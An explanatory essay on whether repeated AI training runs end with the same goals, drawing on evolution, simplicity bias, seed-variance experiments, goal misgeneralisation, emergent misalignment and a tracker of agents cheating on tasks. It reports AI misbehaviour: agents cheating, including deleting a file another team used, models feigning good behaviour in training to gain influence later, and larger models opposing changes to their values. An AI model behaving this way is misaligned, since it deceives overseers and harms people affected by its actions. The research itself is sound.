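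It is less clear that the bias extends to brains. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports it in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins's computer program generates from a few numerical genes, but suggests that evidence from real development will be harder to get. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues leave open whether the bias applies to brains and accept that selection can favour complicated, asymmetric structures. They also warn that the bias may be weak for traits affected by many genes, which probably include most social motives.

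### The same bias in neural networks

Many different settings of a network's parameters also produce the same behaviour. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, each a complete set of answers. The team set the parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. The probability of a function fell with its complexity, K, roughly in proportion to 2^(−K).

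The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, which cancels out the bias toward simple functions. There are about 1,000 functions of complexity 10 and a million of complexity 20, but a random network is about 1,000 times less likely to compute any particular function of complexity 20 than one of complexity 10. The network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of either complexity. Without the bias, nearly all random networks would compute something very complicated.

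The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions give the right answers for those 64 and differ on the rest, so picking one at random would do no better than chance on new inputs. The networks did much better than chance when the target was simple. When the team weakened the bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, the networks learned needlessly complicated functions and made more mistakes on simple targets.

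Gradient descent arrives at a given function with about the same probability as drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. Which of the equally good functions a network learns therefore depends mostly on how parameters map to functions, and less on the search method. Johnston's team cites this work as support for their account of evolution. A forecast that assumes the map biases training as it biases evolution should be roughly right, and ignoring that bias will understate how repeatable both processes are.

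But the bias doesn't make every run alike. Mingard's networks reached many different functions from 1,000 random starts. Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well and training picks each with a probability proportional to 2^(−K). If one goal is a single bit simpler than the other, two runs end with the same goal 56 percent of the time. If it is five bits simpler, they match 94 percent of the time. The simpler goal would appear more often whether or not the developers wanted it.

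This example assumes that we can measure the complexity of a goal, and nobody knows how to do that for a language model. The networks were also tiny. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces.

### How small is a genome?

Evolution and training can both favour simple solutions and still differ in what counts as simple, because a genome stores much less information than a large model. The human genome has about three billion DNA letters at two bits each, or about 6 billion bits. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, usually stored at 16 bits each, or about 6.5 trillion bits. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, estimates that listing the roughly 10^14 connections in a human brain would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, because it takes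 37 bits to name each target neuron out of 10^11.

| | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion letters × 2 bits | 750 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters × 16 bits | 810 gigabytes |
| Connections in a human brain | 10^14 connections × 37 bits | About 460 terabytes |

The model is about 1,000 times as large as the human genome, and a list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times as large. The genome of a worm with 302 neurons and around 7,000 connections could list every connection, but the human genome could not. It has to encode general rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell should connect. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

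These sizes are upper limits on how much a genome or a model can store. A lot of DNA is repetitive, and a lot of parameters do little. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a model's parameters have to hold everything the model has learned, while people learn much of what they know after birth. Zador suggests that training a network could just as well be called "supervised evolution", because training has to do the work of both evolution and learning.

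### Is real friendship cheaper to encode than pretence?

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the bottleneck helped to make human friendship genuine. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if others saw them as good friends.
2. One way to look like a good friend is to be one. Another is to pretend, and betray people whenever it is safe and profitable.
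3. Successful pretence requires knowing when betrayal is safe. A complete guide to lying wouldn't fit in the genome, and our ancestors had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to work it out for themselves.
4. A few genes that make people care about their friends were therefore the simpler solution, and natural selection found it.

*niceness is unnatural* describes empathy as a similar shortcut, one that depends on quirks of the human brain.

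Gradient descent can teach a model a huge number of separate conversational patterns. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it has some bias towards simple solutions but think the bias is much weaker than in natural selection. A model rewarded for seeming friendly could therefore learn what friendly people say in a great many situations without caring about anyone. They expect this to hold even if developers trained AI systems in an imitation of prehistoric tribal life.

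If they are right, anyone who predicts AI motives from human ones will expect too much friendly behaviour. Their argument, like the wider argument that human values are contingent, doesn't imply that training runs using the same recipe will differ from each other, although with more room there may be more solutions that different runs could reach.

The bottleneck can't be the whole explanation for friendship, because other animals have one too, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions. The genome could also encode selfish drives and leave the brain to learn when lying helps, so it doesn't need to contain a guide to lying. Much of the argument therefore depends on our ancestors needing to look honest before they could learn to deceive well.

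It also isn't obvious that more room makes a network's solutions more complicated. Mingard and colleagues tested this by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. For networks with the usual strong bias towards simple functions, raising the limit beyond what the task required made little difference to the number of mistakes. "Help your friends" is a shorter rule than "help your friends unless you can get away with betraying them", so a network might favour it too, as long as betrayal earned no extra reward. But "do whatever scores well" is also short, so a network might favour that rule instead.

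### Putting a bottleneck into a network

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested what a bottleneck does to a network by using small "genomic" networks to generate the connections of a larger one. A genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and gives the strength of the connection between them. The team repeatedly trained the larger network on a task, trained the genomic networks to reproduce its connections, and restarted the larger network from their approximation.

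On a test of recognising handwritten digits, genomic networks with a total of 1,973 parameters generated a larger network with 636,010. The larger network was right 94 percent of the time before any further training, compared with about 98 percent for a fully trained network with no bottleneck.

The result most relevant to goals came from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded for moving forward quickly. Without a bottleneck, agents sometimes learned to run normally but typically found tricks, such as tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, which often earned similar rewards. When the genomic networks had about a fifth as many parameters as the full network, the agents learned only normal running. These agents also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 percent stronger, because those that relied on tricks had to unlearn them first.

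This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a bottleneck can favour a straightforward solution over a collection of tricks. It also suggests that a bottleneck can make outcomes more repeatable, since the agents without one moved in several different ways. But the learning curves came from only four training runs, the compression was tiny compared with the human genome's, and the experiment produced a normal way of running, not a motive. Compression also doesn't always produce general solutions. A network generated from the compressed digit recogniser learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch.

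*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that directly trained networks performed as well as those with a bottleneck, but their connections were much harder to compress. This fits with Mingard's results, because a network can compute a simple function in a complicated way, as the trained network did when it drew a skull by building each side of the face separately.

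Shuvaev and colleagues trained both kinds of network by gradient descent, so gradient descent can work with a bottleneck even though developers usually train models without one. If a bottleneck turned out to favour sincere motives, developers could try adding one.

### Does learning within a lifetime break the analogy?

Pope makes the more sweeping objection that we can learn almost nothing about AI training from human evolution, because evolution works on two levels. Natural selection shapes the brain's learning process, and that process then shapes most of our behaviour. Even at a conservative two updates a second, a brain goes through about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while natural selection makes one small change to the species' genes.

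Pope mainly argues against the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did once culture took off. In his account, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died, until humans began to pass on a useful amount of what they had learned. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so he sees no reason to expect the same leap.

Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception and care more about other things. Some writers treat this as an example of a system pursuing one goal in training and another after release. Pope replies that every brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so prehistoric and modern people are more like separate training runs on different data than like one model trained in the Stone Age and released into a modern city. If he is right,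 the human case shows that new data can produce new goals, but not whether a trained model will keep its goals in unfamiliar situations.

Pope probably gives too little weight to what animals inherit. Zador points out that spiders are born ready to hunt and that young deer mice raised by another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. When genes fix a behaviour this closely, a change of surroundings does leave an animal with behaviour that evolved for different conditions.

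In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of why humans advanced so quickly. He argues that animals pass on more than genes. Their young imitate them, their hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In some areas of a monkey's brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which could help it learn by watching. Since animals could already pass on information in these ways, a sudden ability to pass on learning may not explain the human advance. Culture may instead have begun with a lucky discovery, and nobody knows enough to rule out something similar in AI.

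Commenters objected that channels like these can't carry much general knowledge without language, which seems fair. Either way, this part of the dispute is more about abilities than goals. Kulveit's remark that evolution kept the brains of every species except humans mostly in line with its own "target" is more relevant to goals. It suggests that having two levels doesn't by itself make goals diverge from what selection rewards. But most other species are less able to change the conditions they live in, so they may have had less opportunity to show a mismatch.

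Another critic objected to the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If humans had turned out to care above all about spreading their genes, people would have taken that as an encouraging sign for AI, so the fact that humans care more about other things must be at least slightly discouraging. This is correct, but the effect may be very small. Suppose humans were 90 percent likely to turn out this way if AI training tends to miss its target, and 80 percent likely if it doesn't. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely would then raise their estimate that training tends to miss its target from 50 to only 53 percent. Pope has shown that the evidence is weaker than many people assume, but not that it is worthless.

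### Is a lifetime a better comparison than evolution?

In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare the two processes. Natural selection produced the brain's layout and the rules for changing its connections. Gradient descent is also a rule for changing connections, so it seems to correspond to something that selection produced.

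Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about AI safety, basically agreed. He thinks evolution mostly designed a learning process, including its built-in rewards. He noted that another school, which he associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, considers learning within a lifetime less important, and that Yudkowsky and Soares seem closer to that school. The two sides therefore disagree partly about psychology, which better arguments about AI won't settle.

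If a training run corresponds to a lifetime, two people count as two runs, and the variety of human values is direct evidence about how repeatable training is. Most people develop attachments and some concern for others despite very different upbringings, but they disagree about religion, politics and how far their concern should extend. By this comparison, runs of the same training recipe on different data would produce the same broad drives but differ in the details.

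But people share a recipe that evolution adjusted over millions of years. If human empathy develops reliably because of particular inherited rewards, an AI system without those rewards might just as reliably develop something else. The comparison may help us predict how much training runs that use the same recipe will vary, but not what they will converge on.

A childhood also differs from pretraining because a child feels pain and pleasure, while a model learns to predict what people write about them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that one can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. Reinforcement learning is closer to a childhood, because the model is changed by the consequences of its own actions, but it starts with a model already trained on more text than any person could read. Pope thinks lifetime learning is a better guide than evolution, but mainly because he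 considers evolution such a poor one.

### Models that keep learning after training

A language model can also learn without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model can play it for the rest of the conversation. This brings back something like Pope's second level, with the parameters corresponding to genes and the conversation to a lifetime. Kulveit gave the example of teaching GPT-4 something that did not carry over to a new chat.

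A model can also use the text of a conversation to do longer calculations. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it can take only about 500 successive steps for each word or part of a word it produces. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Its later behaviour then depends partly on this text, which training did not set directly.

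Pope argued that developers would have to do three things to repeat what happened with humans: build an inner learner deliberately, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. The critic who defended evolution as evidence replied that none of this is necessary. An inner learner could arise by accident and would only need to be better than the outer process at whatever mattered. In-context learning gives this reply some support, since it appeared in language models that developers had trained only to predict text.

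Charlie Steiner, another respondent to CuriousApe11, suggested that evolution may become the better comparison again if future systems do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Even then, natural selection would differ from training because it affects a brain's learning only through the number of surviving offspring. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalise what a model does at the end of a long task, after it has learned something along the way, and developers can read much of what the model wrote.

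If this second level becomes important, two copies of the same finished model could start with the same goals but pursue different ones after months of use because their experiences differed. An agent that saves notes for later sessions could carry such a difference forward, much as culture does. Developers could check for these differences by giving several copies long and varied histories and then putting them all in the same unfamiliar situation.

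## Do repeated training runs end with the same goals?

Repeated runs of the same training recipe usually finish with nearly the same score, and they tend to share the behaviours that training rewarded directly. They differ more on inputs that training didn't cover. Researchers have rarely counted how often runs end with different goals, and the clearest cases of this involve small agents in simple games. For language models, most of the evidence concerns opinions and bad behaviour, which are easier to measure than goals.

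### Pretraining the same model ten times

Pretraining a large model costs so much that developers rarely repeat it just to see what changes. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this with small models from the Pythia family, adding nine new runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text and settings, but each had different starting parameters and a different arrangement of the text into batches.

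Average accuracy was similar among the ten runs of each size, but individual answers matched less well. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that luck would produce:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would match by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs would match by chance on a quarter of the questions, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer on 62.5 percent of them.

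This resembles Lenski's bacteria, which were about equally fit but carried different mutations. The resemblance may be superficial, because small models guess a lot, and two models that guess on the same question will often disagree even if they don't differ in any important way.

Only two of the 50 runs produced models with unusual accuracy for their size. Both models were among the largest, and in both cases the loss had jumped during training. A developer would notice a jump like that, but training could also produce an unusual goal without affecting the loss.

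Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the runs at each size to compare the probabilities that models give to every possible next word. If two models give word s the probabilities P(s) and Q(s), the difference between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

D = Σ P(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s))

It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model gives two words probabilities of 80 and 20 percent and the other gives them 60 and 40 percent, it is about 0.09.

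At first, all the runs gave every word roughly the same probability. Between about steps 16 and 256 they became much more alike, as they all learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, when they were starting to use the surrounding text, and slowly became more alike after that. Larger models reconverged faster, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were getting better at predicting real text even while they diverged.

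The effect of size is encouraging for anyone who wants large models to be repeatable, but the largest of these models had only about a thousandth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. The runs made similar predictions for common words and for grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions for rare words differed more after training than before. Goals that matter only in rare situations might also vary between runs, but word predictions can't establish that.

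### Equal scores from different rules

An older experiment matches the microbial pattern more closely. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting parameters of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

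The team then tested the models on sentences that expose a shortcut. If a doctor visited a lawyer, it doesn't follow that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that only checks whether the same words appear will answer that it does. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs. The models had learned different rules that worked about equally well on ordinary examples, much as Lenski's populations did nearly equally well on glucose but differed widely on maltose.

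An unfamiliar test doesn't always reveal such differences. The swaps belonged to one of six main categories of trick question, and the runs performed fairly consistently on the other five. A test reveals a difference only if the rules that the runs have learned lead to different answers on it, and such a test is hard to design for goals that nobody has thought of.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. Grouping them by whether they used grammar or relied on shared words gave almost the same groups as sorting them by their valley in the loss landscape. A loss barrier between these models therefore indicated a difference in behaviour, unlike in the two-parameter network, where opposite solutions behaved identically. The experiment also shows that runs from one pretrained model can diverge,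 although they are usually more stable than runs from scratch.

Some of the measured variation between training runs comes from the choice of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. With unlimited test questions, it would have been an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for only about 7 percent of the smaller model's variance (the square of the standard deviation), compared with 86 percent of the larger model's. The larger model was much less repeatable, the opposite of what Fehlauer and colleagues found in pretraining, so size alone doesn't guarantee consistency.

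### When the score varies and the habit doesn't

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found what looks like the reverse of the microbial pattern. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek, which the original models never did in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. Three models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds all reasoned in Greek, but they scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on a Greek reasoning test.

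Unequal scores can still fit the microbial pattern, because Lenski's populations were alike in the traits under selection but differed in others. The Greek training examples consistently showed reasoning in Greek, so it is not surprising that every run acquired that habit. The test score also depended on things the examples taught less reliably. The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, and it did much worse on logic. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known. Most of the examples with reasoning also had correct answers, so someone could reasonably have expected accuracy to be stable too.

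Kirouane and Petrocheilos later trained a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded accuracy but not the choice of language. The model still reasoned in Greek 98.2 percent of the time. A goal that a model acquires early could persist in the same way if later training neither rewards nor penalises it.

Many experiments on language models use three seeds, which are too few to establish that a result is certain. If 63 percent of training runs were exceptions, three runs would still include no exceptions about 5 percent of the time (0.37³). By the usual 95 percent standard, three matching runs therefore rule out only exception rates above 63 percent.

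### Do runs end up with the same opinions?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured opinions across repeated runs. They used American survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differ, such as Democrats and Republicans. They made 11 sets of training examples, with the share of Democratic answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and gave each finished model an agreement score:

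agreement = D/(D + R)

D is the number of questions on which the model chose the Democratic majority's answer, and R is the number on which it chose the Republican majority's. A score of 0.5 means that D and R are equal.

The team started with three pretrained models of seven or eight billion parameters and tried five sequences of post-training. Every sequence began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers. Some then added GRPO, direct preference optimisation (DPO), or both in either order. DPO makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one.

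Training with three different seeds produced models with similar opinions. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and the sequence. Changing the share of Democratic examples in supervised fine-tuning moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99. The seed mattered much less than the data, so a laboratory could predict the opinions of its own next model much better than those of a competitor's model trained on different data.

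On two of the three models, adding GRPO after supervised fine-tuning made runs with different seeds differ more, with a standard deviation of 0.064 instead of 0.033 or 0.023. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO trains on answers randomly sampled from the model, so different seeds lead to different rewards. But on the third model, GRPO made the runs more alike. The order of the stages also mattered. Models trained with DPO before GRPO exaggerated the majority opinion in their data less than models trained with GRPO first.

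The most interesting result concerns models that ended with similar opinions. Liu and colleagues told them to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Separately, they shrank the parameter changes from the last stage of training, which partly undid it. These are the average shares of answers that flipped to the other party's in Llama 3.1 8B models with two stages of training:

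| Leaning after the first stage | Final leaning | Flipped when told to | Flipped when the last stage was partly undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Democratic | 39 percent | 13 percent |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14 percent | 1 percent |
| Republican | Democratic | 2 percent | 59 percent |

A survey would put all these models in the same category, but the formerly Republican ones were the hardest to talk out of their new opinions and the easiest to change back by altering their parameters. This also fits the microbial pattern well, because models that scored similarly on one measure still had large differences that came from their histories. The match isn't perfect, since the Democratic category includes every score above 0.6, and the groups may have differed somewhat within it.

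These are also probably not values in any deep sense. When the team reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so more Democratic examples made a model's answers more Republican. The models had partly learned which option numbers to choose. Scores may therefore be consistent across seeds because each run learned to favor, say, the first option.

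### Do more capable models want the same things?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared the preferences of 23 different models. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then estimated how much each model valued each outcome, assuming that the value varies a little from one question to the next. If outcome x has average value μₓ and variance σₓ², and likewise for y, the probability that the model prefers x is

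P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models had more similar values, even across model families. This suggests that different training recipes could produce models with similar goals, though not necessarily good ones. In the same study, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

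The weak point is how the models' preferences were measured. Liu and colleagues asked three ordinary chat models the same survey questions in five formats, without first applying their own opinion training. When the options were in reverse order, the models' choices differed from those in the other formats on roughly half the questions. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so that a habit of choosing the first option wouldn't look like a real preference. But a model with that habit then appears indifferent, even if it does prefer one of the options.

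Random errors can also make preferences seem to converge when they don't. Suppose every model has the same preferences, but weak models' answers contain random errors that vary as much as the preferences do. Two weak models' measured preferences would then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, while those of two strong models that made no errors would have a correlation of 1. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models answer more consistently, so random errors could account for some of the apparent convergence. They could check by measuring every model twice. If a weak model's two sets of results also had a correlation of only 0.5, error alone would explain the gap.

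### Shared data or a shared optimiser?

Even if the convergence is real, gradient descent might not be the cause. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because they were pretrained on much of the same text.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, provide some evidence for the influence of shared text. They trained networks of three quite different designs, using six seeds for each. For each seed, all three designs saw the same passages at the same steps. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93, both between seeds and between designs.

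But most of this agreement comes from ordinary features of English that any competent model would learn. Across all the models in the study, three simple properties explained up to 98 percent of the variation in word probabilities: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the sentence. A correlation of 0.93 also leaves about 14 percent of the variance unshared (1 − 0.93²), which could easily include differences in goals.

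Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied how post-training changes a model's existing tendencies. They asked two families of models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, using 100 different wordings. Before post-training, the digits the models chose most often depended heavily on the wording. After supervised fine-tuning, every wording produced nearly the same distribution, and it closely matched one the pretrained model had already produced for a particular wording. Later stages mostly made the most common answers even more common.

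Fine-tuning therefore seems to have selected one of the pretrained model's existing habits instead of creating a new one, much as the fruit flies readapted using variants they already carried. One family's pretrained distributions could also predict what fine-tuning produced in the other. Similar pretraining text might explain this, but the Allen Institute for AI designed the post-training of both families, so similar post-training data could explain part of the match.

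Models can also pick up preferences from each other. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite opinions answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models shifted slightly towards their teachers' opinions, although their training data contained no opinion questions. On the survey questions that the teachers had been trained on, the average gap between smaller models with opposite teachers was between 1.5 and 5.6 percentage points, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers. When one company trains a model on the output of another company's model, a preference that the two models share may have been inherited rather than developed independently.

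None of these experiments isolates the optimiser's effect, because gradient descent trained all the models. The comparisons between evolution strategies and GRPO changed the training method while keeping the pretrained model and the tasks the same, but they measured accuracy and forgetting, not goals. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models on two collections of text, using the same two optimisers for each. If the goal changed with the text but not with the optimiser, similar goals in different companies' models would mainly be a sign that the companies had trained them on the same text.

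### How often do agents learn the wrong goal?

Simple games make it easier to tell goals apart. *Goal misgeneralisation* means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The agents that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin are the standard example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a follow-up that trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin appeared in a random place. The more often it did, the less likely the agents were to ignore it and run to the end.

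When the coin was always at the end, which of the two goals the agents learned was not random. Going to the end seems to have been easier to learn than getting the coin, so repeated training runs can produce the same error quite consistently.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, in which agents collected apples for reward and picked up shields as protection from monsters. Agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps still preferred shields after all the monsters had gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had some periods without monsters, and they learned to pick up shields only when they needed them. The developers' choice of episode length determined which goal the agents learned.

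Chance can also determine the goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined agents that had learned to find an object and then had to choose between one of the same colour and one of the same shape. Retraining with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, and some seeds produced agents that behaved unlike the rest.

The agents probably behave differently because they detect their target through different colour channels. A digital image stores red, green and blue separately, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Suppose an agent trained to find a yellow line must choose between a yellow gem and a red line. If it detects its target through the green channel, it can see only the gem. If it uses the red channel, it can see both objects and may prefer the line. One agent seems to want yellow things and the other seems to want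 lines, but the difference is in how they see, which shows how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. This also fits the microbial pattern, since both channels work perfectly well in training.

### Does narrow bad training spread in the same way every time?

In language models, the nearest thing to a repeatable change of goal is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in GPT-4o after training on incorrect advice in several fields, including car maintenance, but not after training on correct advice in the same fields. The researchers ran three seeds for each set of examples. After training on insecure code, only 200 harmless examples were needed to suppress the misbehaviour.

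The effect is less dependable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 8 and 671 billion parameters. Only two showed it consistently across seeds. The other ten did not necessarily behave unpredictably, since a model that never becomes misaligned is also consistent. Larger models were more susceptible, so a developer who tested only a small model could be falsely reassured.

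The length of training also mattered. In 67 percent of the cases where Schreiber and Goldstein used medical examples, stopping training early prevented the model from becoming generally untruthful. Two companies could therefore use the same data and get models that differ in honesty because one trained for longer.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the steps at each stage of training, to look for a run that fitted the bad examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere. It found no strong example. A model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning also partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterward. The result therefore seems to depend more on the starting model and the examples than on the exact course of training. This conclusion is tentative, because the search could have missed a better-behaved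 solution.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour after fine-tuning on 13 sets of examples, and it warns that two models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour may be misaligned in entirely different ways. One model might lie in 20 percent of tests and never seek power, while another seeks power in 20 percent and never lies. With equal numbers of each test, both models have an overall rate of 10 percent. Researchers who compared only that figure would wrongly conclude that training had converged.

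### Why different developers' models are not replays

Differences between companies are much larger than most differences between seeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, records how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the rates, averaged over 25 scenarios:

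| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

This range is not a reliable measure of how unpredictable training is, because the models may differ in their data, size, rewards and safety training. Comparing them is more like comparing wild species than Lenski's flasks. Gray Swan tested each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal, but each time with the same finished model, so the repeats show only how much one model's behaviour varies. If OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra again with a new seed, we couldn't tell from the table whether its cheating rate would be 0.8 percent again or 8 percent.

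Google's three models alone cover most of the range, so the differences aren't simply between companies. CyberScoop reported that Britain's AI Security Institute found no relationship between cheating and capability in its own tests on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and that researchers attributed the cheating to training techniques. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists the rates in those tests as 11.4 to 14.1 percent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 to 9.1 percent for two from Anthropic. By December, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate on Gray Swan's test. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the change in ranking is what we would expect if developers notice a fault and adjust the next model's training to correct it.

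A cheating rate also doesn't show which goal a model has. A model whose only goal is to avoid getting caught could score close to zero on a test where cheating is easy to detect.

### Predicting motives from what training reinforces

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model can be used to forecast an AI's motives without using the history of any species. In this model, a motive is a pattern of computation inside the AI that influences what the AI does. A pattern gains or loses influence depending on whether training reinforces or discourages the behaviour it causes. To make a forecast, one asks which behaviour training will reinforce, which motives would produce it, and how likely the AI was to have each motive in the first place.

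Several kinds of motive can produce high-scoring behaviour in training. A model's goal might be high reward itself. It might have another goal, such as gaining influence after its release, and behave well in training because that helps achieve it. Or it might have several narrower drives that together produce high-scoring behaviour. If all of these lead to the same actions in training, the motive a model ends up with depends on which were more likely to begin with.

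Suppose a model has two motives, A and B. B starts with a tenth of A's influence, and each round of training multiplies each motive's influence by the reward it earns. If B earns 1 percent more than A in every round, it overtakes A after 232 rounds (1.01^232 is just over 10). If both earn the same, B stays at a tenth of A's influence however long training continues.

This reasoning fits much of the evidence from repeated runs. The coin agents learned the easier of two equally rewarded goals, and the error became rarer once moving the coin made one goal more rewarding. Emergent misalignment depended heavily on the starting model, which suggests that how much influence each motive has before fine-tuning affects the result. This reasoning also implies that runs from one pretrained model should often agree even on motives that the reward doesn't distinguish, because they start with the same balance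 of motives.

The main weakness of the behavioural selection model is that nobody can yet measure how much influence each motive has in a large pretrained model. Reinforcement may also never act on a motive that rarely affects what the model does, so the better-rewarded motive doesn't always become dominant within the length of a real training run. The behavioural selection model is therefore more useful for choosing which goals to test for than for predicting how often each will appear. Developers still need to repeat the training to find out how often each goal appears.
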